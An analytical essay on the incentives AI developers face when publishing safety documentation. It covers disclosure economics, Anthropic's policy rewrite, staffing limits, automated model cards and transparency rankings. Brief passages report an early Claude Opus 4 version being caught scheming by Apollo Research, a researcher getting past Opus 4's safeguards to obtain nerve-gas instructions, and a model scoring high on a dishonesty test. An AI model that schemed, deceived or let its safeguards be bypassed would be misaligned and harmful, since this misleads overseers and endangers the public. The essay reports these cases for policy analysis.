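Publishing AI risk documentation can bring a company recruits, customers and some influence over future laws. It can also delay a launch and give journalists, lawyers and rivals information they can use. Economists have studied this trade-off in ordinary products for decades, and their original theory predicts that almost every company will publish.

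### Why silence should collapse

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies can't hide poor quality by keeping quiet, because buyers will assume the worst of a company that doesn't publish.

Imagine a large number of AI companies whose safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay each company what they think its score is, so a company that doesn't publish its score is paid the average score of all the companies that don't publish.

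If nobody published, that average would be 50, and every company above 50 would earn more by publishing. Once they did, the silent companies would range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so every company above 25 would publish too. The average would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only the worst company was still silent. Economists call this unraveling.

Real companies often don't behave like this. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association fought a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display hygiene grades. If unraveling worked, all but the dirtiest restaurants would already have been advertising their hygiene. The lack of voluntary disclosure is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

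According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unraveling requires that publishing be free and that buyers know the company has the information. In the 1980s, economists worked out what happens when either condition fails.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost stops the unraveling partway. Suppose publishing costs 15 points, so a company with a score of t keeps t − 15 if it publishes. If every company below t stays silent, the silent companies average t/2. A company exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way:

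t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30

When publishing costs 15, companies with scores below 30 stay silent, and buyers pay them 15. A company with a score of 40 publishes because it keeps 25 after the cost, more than the 15 it would get by staying silent. A company with a score of 20 would keep only 5, so it doesn't publish. The cutoff is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure is possible even when publishing has a cost, unless some company would be worse off publishing than paying nothing and being seen by buyers as the worst company. In this example, a company with a score of 10 would end up with −5 after paying to publish, but with 0 if buyers saw it as the worst, so full disclosure fails.

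### When nobody knows who ran the tests

Ronald Dye dropped the other condition in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the companies have no test results. Buyers know the proportion but can't tell which companies have results.

Take 200 companies. One hundred have no results and an average score of 50. The other hundred have results running evenly from 0 to 100, and those below some cutoff t stay silent. That makes t silent companies with results, averaging t/2. The average score of everyone who is silent is then:

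(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

At the cutoff, a company earns the same whether it publishes its score or stays silent, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.4.

Companies with results below 41 therefore hide them, and buyers pay these companies 41, which is more than they deserve. About 41 of the 141 silent companies, or 29%, are hiding bad results. Buyers know that some are doing this, but they can't lower the price they pay silent companies any further without being unfair to the hundred that have nothing to publish.

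*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines the two obstacles in one model. Doing the same here gives the last row of this table:

| Cost of publishing | Companies with no results | Companies with results that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Only the worst | 0 |
| 15 points | None | Below 30 | 15 |
| None | 10% | Below 24 | 24 |
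| None | 50% | Below 41 | 41 |
| 15 points | 50% | Below 57 | 42 |

With both obstacles, even some companies with above-average results stay silent.

### Why an unfinished test gives cover

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has results, but an AI company can decide not to run a test or to stop one halfway.

If testing is free, a company with no idea how its model would do should test it. In the example with free publishing and half the companies untested, the company would get 41 without a test and an average of 59 with one, because it could publish a good result and hide a bad one. But a company that already expects a score in the 20s gains nothing commercially from confirming it. Finishing the test could hurt the company, because an employee might leak the result or the company's own safety framework might require expensive safeguards.

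An unfinished assessment protects a company in two ways, as long as outsiders can't tell whether the company ran its tests. The company has no bad result to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is hiding one. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, observers couldn't tell whether the tests were unfinished or Google was holding back the results.

Similar problems arise when a company does publish, since it might have run fifty tests and reported thirty. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that full disclosure also fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence a company has and the company can't prove that it has no more. Results can also be out of date. In *Information Divergence*'s model, companies with fresh information pay to certify it, while those with stale information stay silent. A developer that last tested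 an earlier version of its AI model therefore has a reason to be vague about dates.

### Where the theory doesn't fit AI companies

In these economic models, buyers pay for safety, but many AI customers care more about price and ability. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded on Hugging Face despite their thin safety documentation. If someone used an AI model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so even well-informed customers would undervalue safety.

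The models also assume that a company with results knows its score and can prove it. Anthropic (2026) says it can't always tell whether an AI model has passed one of its danger thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get a better answer, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

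Publishing may help a company attract recruits as well as customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this but points out that candidates have a reason to flatter the company.

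Publishing can also give a company influence over the law. Anthropic says its framework helped shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. A company whose existing practices become the legal minimum has less to change than its competitors.

Writing a report can also help a company internally, writes Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's safety framework, in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He worked on a 2025 report about Anthropic's safeguards and found that collecting everything in one place helped the team see its biggest weaknesses. Since then, colleagues who want to loosen a safeguard have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

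### The penalty for candour

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model clearly helped participants in trials on acquiring biological weapons. It also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had caught an early version scheming and advised against releasing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) used both findings in an article arguing that Opus 4 showed how fragile voluntary governance is.

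Much of that criticism was fair, because Anthropic had weakened some of its security rules before the launch and apparently didn't ask Apollo to test the final version. But a developer that had never hired Apollo would have given the newsletter less to criticise.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, complains that informing the public about risks gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He has an interest in presenting the company's openness as a sacrifice, and it's hard to see much commercial damage. Gallagher wrote that Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue by spring 2026. It might have earned more with better press, but bad press didn't drive customers away in large numbers.

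A risk report could also help someone sue the company. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, and a document describing the danger in advance helps prove that it knew. In a case about a boy's suicide, a judge decided that product liability law applies to Character.AI, a chatbot service, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter. Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability.

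Withholding a finished report gives a company only limited legal protection, because a court can usually make a defendant hand over unpublished documents. Legal risk gives a company more reason to avoid running the test, or to have lawyers remove most of the admissions from the report. Publishing a warning can help the company's defence by showing that it told users about the danger. It is unclear how much these legal risks have cost AI developers.

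Rivals and attackers read these documents too. The newsletter reported that a researcher got around Opus 4's safeguards and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas. A detailed list of a model's weak points would be very useful to anyone trying to do the same. Rivals could learn from details of how a company trains its models, though Amodei says he wants them to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

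A company can also lose time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

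That delay was for safety work, though, and waiting for documentation should usually take less time. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks after the model, so waiting for it would have delayed the launch by three weeks at most, and by less if Google had started writing earlier.

### Good reasons and convenient ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives four grounds for removing material from a public Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. All four are legitimate, but the list is explicitly incomplete, and the intellectual property ground extends to "other confidential business information", under which a company could withhold almost any embarrassing fact.

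One way to test whether a company has a good reason for withholding information is to ask whether it would also withhold flattering information of the same kind. Instructions for getting around a filter are dangerous to publish however good the company's other results are. But a poor score on an honesty test is no more useful to an attacker than a good one, so a company that publishes only its good scores is probably protecting its reputation.

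A dangerous passage is a reason to remove that passage, but not to withhold the whole report or its overall finding. A tight launch schedule can explain why a report is late, but not why it never appears.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers judge whether the company's redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to the reviewers' disagreements. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic's own leadership, board or oversight trust decides whether the redactions are significant. As a partial check, many employees can read the full version and object, and the company has invited reviews that the policy didn't require.

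### Credit now, cost later

A company that makes a safety promise gets much of the credit right away. Governments welcome the promise, journalists report it, and people who worry about AI feel better about working there. The burden of keeping the promise comes months or years later, when a model is ready to launch and competitors are close behind. Breaking it then may do some damage, but the company keeps the staff it hired and whatever it gained from the early goodwill.

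Vague wording makes this easier, because it takes no effort to write and can be valuable at launch. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework should then have required safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

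xAI had set its dishonesty limit only a week before waiving it for Grok Code Fast 1. The limit was 50% on a test called MASK, and the model scored 71.9%. In July 2024, well before either case, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have matching safeguards ready or pause. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea that year. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite of the policy a month later.

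Karnofsky says the promises worked well at first. To meet the safeguards for its third level, ASL-3, Anthropic had to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

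The next levels were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to mean protecting the models from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. But the research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

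This gave Anthropic a strong reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", as well as pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders would have trouble checking because the company assessed its own models.

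On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The main changes were:

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, with an exception if rivals go ahead | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against state-backed theft | Expected of Anthropic at the next level | Recommended for the whole industry |
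| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Future safety work | Higher levels, mostly undefined | A public "Roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Regular reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

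Karnofsky adds that if Anthropic paused alone, it wouldn't persuade governments to act while the evidence of danger remains unclear. He expects a pause would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also thinks Anthropic will write its Risk Reports more honestly if an unwelcome finding doesn't force it to pause.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

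In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz cites a written exchange about when Anthropic would pause. A critic complained that the policy didn't make this clear, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

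The policy's text gives each side some support. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed it when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the promise to pause as close to unconditional.

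Even Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he insisted that the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz similarly gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of waiting until a launch forced it, but said the company now offers only statements of intent.

Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The finding doesn't show that the other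 three companies were following Anthropic.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is believable, partly because it is awkward for his employer, but it doesn't settle how to respond. The old threshold created pressure because crossing it would have had serious consequences. Removing those consequences makes it easier to judge a model honestly, but the judgment then has less effect. Anthropic could instead have kept the threshold and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky was wary of relying on outside reviewers so early, because few suitable ones existed and Anthropic would struggle to rebut an unfair review without revealing secrets.

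Some evidence supports his view that the new arrangement would still produce results. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its published rating for one kind of misalignment risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records that the company finished a project on attacking its own safeguards in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal partly because it thought it could meet it, and it judged for itself whether it had.

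The six-week training delay is more surprising, since Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe a policy like this would make any leading company slow down significantly. Anthropic then delayed training though no policy forced it to, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Announcing a delay after taking it avoids the timing problem, because the company accepts the setback before it gets the credit. Still, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how long the training delay lasted and why it happened.

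## How far do short staffing and tight deadlines explain the gaps?

People who document AI systems often say they have too little time and help to do it well. This is a real obstacle at small companies. Large companies have enough people but mostly reward them for launching products, so the gaps in their documentation seem to come more from decisions about what staff should work on.

### What it takes to finish a document

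One person rarely knows everything that belongs in a model card. The developer who trained the model may not know who collected the data or how customers will use the finished product. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 people who worked on AI documentation. Twelve were at companies that sell AI platforms, eight at big technology companies and four at consultancies. One interviewee had to go through several colleagues to find one fact about a model input. Others couldn't ask the person who built the model, who had left the company. This was a common problem when large companies tried to document older models.

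Engineers usually do the writing because they know the technical details. Some found it hard to explain those details to nontechnical readers, and one said they couldn't write code and documentation in the same hour. Someone else may then have to approve the result. For example, Canadian privacy officials review an impact assessment before a department publishes it. *AI Transparency Atlas* attributes some of the gaps to poor coordination between engineers, safety teams and communications staff, but presents no interviews or survey to support this.

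The writing itself can be quick. A Hugging Face employee took about 40 minutes to write each of the detailed cards for the download experiment in 2022. Forms about datasets take longer. In summer 2020, Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to fill in a 51-question form about a dataset they had recently used. Most of those who did the exercise took between 30 minutes and three hours.

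Heger and colleagues analyzed 11 completed forms, and only one had consistently detailed answers. The software engineer who wrote it spent five to six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of those hours writing the answers and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. So writing good answers didn't take much more time than the others had spent.

The other participants often left a question blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Five said there was nothing the dataset shouldn't be used for. But the exercise had no consequences, and all but two participants chose datasets that would never leave the company. They might have taken more care over a public document.

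A system card for a leading AI model takes far more work because the company first has to run the tests it reports. It can't speed up all of them by spending more, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial on biological weapons.

The parts about risk also seem to be the hardest to write. Respondents to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a 2022 survey of eight people, generally agreed that the sections on uses, limitations and risks were the most difficult. The sample is tiny, but several of Chang and Custis's interviewees also struggled with questions about how others might use or misuse a model.

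Short staffing and tight deadlines could help explain why far fewer Hugging Face model cards have a limitations section than a training section. An author in a hurry will probably skip the limitations section because it's harder to write. But an author who doesn't want to admit a model's weaknesses will skip it too, so we can't tell from the missing sections alone which explanation is right.

### Whose job is it?

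In many organisations, documenting risks has been a side project. Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, who were trying to make AI products fairer or safer. Fourteen worked on this alone. Eleven had no official role in it and volunteered their time on top of their normal jobs.

One interviewee said that raising the subject led colleagues to ask, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers' performance reviews often had no place for the work. In several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Rakova and colleagues found most of their interviewees through contacts in the field. An organisation where nobody did this work couldn't appear in the sample, so the typical company was probably doing even less.

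Staff get little credit for writing documentation. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," a data scientist told Heger and colleagues. Engineers in Chang and Custis's study also said documentation didn't affect their evaluations or promotions. Part of the problem is that the person writing it already knows how the model works, so most of the benefit goes to whoever has to use the model later.

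*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 51 publications and found the same pattern. Organisations typically don't prioritise documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Staff under time pressure sometimes copy text from documents about other systems, and they forget details they didn't record during development. However, the review relies heavily on Heger and colleagues' study, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

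Other research suggests the problem goes beyond one company. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying AI systems.

Newer staffing surveys don't measure the shortage very well. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. That could mean anything from a new committee to a full set of impact assessments. The figure also comes from a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people, so it is older than the report's title suggests.

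ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Forty-seven percent of respondents thought their team was short of technical staff, and half expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months.

Some organisations give AI governance to their privacy staff, so cuts to those teams could mean fewer people to review impact assessments. But ISACA asked about privacy teams in general, and part of the drop could come from different people answering each year. ISACA and the IAPP both sell training and professional certificates, which gives them an interest in publicising a shortage of skilled staff.

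### Who can delay a launch?

A product can launch before its risk document is ready if the person writing the document can't delay the launch. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Most described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened the launch date.

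A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule, and executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often brought in the ethics staff only after training the model, when a major change was most expensive. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

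Frequent reorganisations made things worse because ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Dave (not his real name), had started his company's AI ethics work but later left. He worried that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and the company gave him no protection if he did.

These companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, so they weren't short of staff overall. They chose how many people would work on ethics and how much authority those people would have. The interviewees may not be typical, since Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study also covers ethics work in general, and the people who write safety reports at leading AI developers may have more power.

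Some companies have used deadlines to encourage documentation. Several of Chang and Custis's interviewees described requiring a finished document before a product could pass its launch review, or adding documentation to the project plan as a task. One engineer found it rewarding to complete that task like any other. Chang and Custis didn't measure whether the documents improved, but a launch requirement gives the product manager a reason to find someone to write them.

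### Shorter tests and a dissolved team

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, down from several months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month, it published the system card for o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing the models.

Shorter testing doesn't necessarily delay a report. It could even help a company publish on time, because the staff have fewer results to write up. But the tests may miss something, and a reader can't easily tell from the finished document how much more the testers would have found with another month.

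OpenAI's Superalignment team is a less clear case. The company set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

OpenAI had released GPT-4o a few days earlier and didn't publish the system card until August. The loss of the team probably doesn't explain the delay, because the launch came first and the team mainly did long-term research rather than tests for each release. OpenAI's documentation didn't obviously get worse afterwards, either. Of the five leading models whose documents *AI Transparency Atlas* compared in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. The loss of the team could still have made OpenAI's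 models less safe in ways that a system card wouldn't reveal.

### Would more staff fix it?

If a lack of resources were the main problem, the richest companies would have the most complete and punctual documentation. Large developers did score higher than small ones in *AI Transparency Atlas*, though its search method may have exaggerated the gap.

But Google, one of the richest companies in the world, published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. It had people who could write the card, since they finished it soon after the launch. IBM spends far less on AI than Google but has scored far higher in an academic ranking of transparency. Magic, a small start-up that builds AI for programmers, published a safety framework within weeks of promising one, while the much larger Mistral still has not.

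A shortage means that nobody is available to do the work. If somebody is available but the company gives them something else to do, the problem is its priorities. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the company would do with one more employee. The chief technology officer of a start-up told Chang and Custis that, if asked to choose between hiring a risk manager and another data scientist, the board would choose the data scientist.

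That start-up was short of money, and another start-up interviewee called documentation a "luxury". But the extra employee would have worked on the product, so modest growth wouldn't have produced a better risk document. A large company has less excuse, because it can move an engineer to documentation for a week without hiring anyone.

Some shortages are harder to solve. A company can't quickly find more specialists who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and Karnofsky says there are few suitable outside reviewers for Anthropic's reports. Such shortages could explain why a difficult assessment is late or incomplete, but not why a developer fails to write down what its own staff already know.

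### What software can fill in

Language models can now write much of a model card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built MCGenie, which drafts a card from the files published with a model, such as its research paper and configuration files. They tested it on 48 popular Hugging Face models and compared the drafts with the developers' own cards.

Three other AI models checked the drafts for factual errors, with the third used only when the first two disagreed. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 faulty sections, so about 2% of all sections contained an error. The researchers didn't check these verdicts by hand, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Most of the errors were details that didn't match the source, such as the wrong dataset size. In about 23% of cases, MCGenie made an unsupported claim,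 such as inferring a model's language specialty from its name.

The tool filled some gaps and left others. This table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in a given section:

| Section | Blank in developers' cards | Blank in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Uses to avoid | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
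| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Results for separate groups or conditions | 14 | 20 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

MCGenie did well on data preparation, which developers often describe in a paper but leave off the card. It did worse on caveats and recommendations, where developers had written things that the tool couldn't find in the other files. Almost no developers had reported results for combinations of groups, such as older women, and the tool could add little there.

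Toma and colleagues also removed one type of file at a time and found that the research paper mattered most. This limits how much the tool can help the developers with the worst documentation, since someone who uploads a model without a card often hasn't written a paper either. The 48 test models were also unusually well documented, because the researchers picked only models with cards of at least 1,000 words.

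In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 models and datasets. They had ten language models write cards from research papers alone, then compared the results with reference cards based on the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. The best performer, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, left out 21% of the fields filled in on the reference model cards. Giving it the code and the Hugging Face page as well barely helped, so it was also leaving out information that its sources contained.

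On average, the ten language models filled in more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but less than half of those on ethical considerations. GPT-5 Mini filled in only 22% of the model card fields, yet the AI judges gave its writing 4.28 out of 5. Other AI models had also written the reference cards, so the test partly measures how closely one model's output matches another's. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

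Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes and miss less. But if nobody has tested whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, there is no result for them to find in what they read. A developer could have an AI agent run the test, which might make testing much cheaper, but the developer would still have to decide to run it and to publish the score if it was bad.

Automation can also make a card look more complete than it is. In 2022 Hugging Face built a tool that suggests standard text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on what popular cards say about the same type of model. The company reported that the suggestions led people to create more cards. A developer can accept the text without testing anything, and a researcher who counts filled sections would still mark that section as complete.

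Winecoff and Bogen point out that software has trouble recovering the reasons behind a design decision, which are often crucial for judging harm. If a company automates everything else, the parts people still have to write by hand may go out of date first. Heger and colleagues add that automation conflicts with one purpose of the form, which is to make people think about their data. Some of their participants said that answering the questions had made them think about their data, even datasets that weren't part of the exercise.

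## Do rankings and public criticism make companies disclose more?

Rankings have got some AI companies to publish more, but mainly companies that agreed to take part, and many of those later dropped out. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities use it to score companies that make foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. When Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* launched it in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, said these companies were becoming less transparent.

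### How the index awards points

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the first two editions, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 35 covered how the company distributes the model and how people use it.

Two researchers score each company independently, and the company can then contest the result. Companies earn points for publishing information, whether or not it is flattering. One indicator is whether a company discloses the wages of the people who label its data, and a company earns the point even if those wages are low.

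For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies. The average score was 37. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12.

### The rise in 2024

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Of the 19 developers contacted, 14 agreed. The average score rose to 58, and developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

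Some of these disclosures were substantial. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. Writer, an American company in the same market, disclosed that building its model had emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough.

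The new information added 14.2 points per developer, so without it the average would have been about 44. The other seven points of the rise could have come from a different set of companies, newer models, or information that the researchers missed in 2023. They probably did miss some, since an AI agent they tried alongside human searchers in 2025 found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

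Three developers chose the same model in both years, which makes their scores easier to compare. Under the same ranking and the same request, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, while Meta rose only from 54 to 60 and OpenAI from 48 to 49.

### Why the average fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 40.7, about 17 points lower than in the previous edition. Stanford's summary was headlined *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the two scores are not directly comparable.

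The researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, replaced 55 and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but the new rules required it to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The companies changed too. Five developers from 2024 were missing, and they had averaged about 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Nine companies appear in both editions:

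| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | Not available | 55 | 49 |

The average score of these nine companies fell by six points, about a third of the headline drop. Meta and Mistral account for all of that six-point fall. The other seven scored slightly higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, even with stricter indicators, because IBM and Writer gained more than the other five lost.

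Mistral's 37-point fall is hard to interpret. In 2024 the company wrote its own report about a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers had to search for information about Medium 3, whose weights Mistral has not released. Meta's 29-point fall is better evidence that the company became less open, because Meta submitted a report both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and, unlike with Llama 2, did not describe which behaviours the model should avoid.

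Other companies also stopped disclosing some facts, and stricter scoring can't explain that. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had published the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of an earlier model, but not of its newer one.

IBM scored 95 in the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still lists the third edition as the latest.

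### Company choice or incentives?

IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, and Midjourney and Mistral got none. Wan and colleagues infer that individual companies' choices matter more than industry-wide pressure. Competition and lawsuits didn't prevent IBM from disclosing this information, and the market didn't force Midjourney to disclose it.

One way to test this is to see whether similar companies get similar scores. These averages use the final 2025 scores:

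| Type of company | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 |
| Serves both businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 |
| Serves mainly consumers | 2 | 23 |
| Releases its main model's weights | 5 | 50 |
| Keeps the weights private | 8 | 35 |
| Established technology company | 6 | 41 |
| Start-up | 7 | 40 |

Being an established company makes almost no difference. (The paper reports a wider gap, apparently because it counted xAI as a start-up in the averages but as an established company in the text.)

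Open release doesn't explain much of the difference in scores either. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the average for open developers, but the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average 30, below the closed developers' average. A company can let anyone download a model and still say little about how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

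Having business customers looks more important. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, and some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask. IBM uses trust as a selling point in its advertising.

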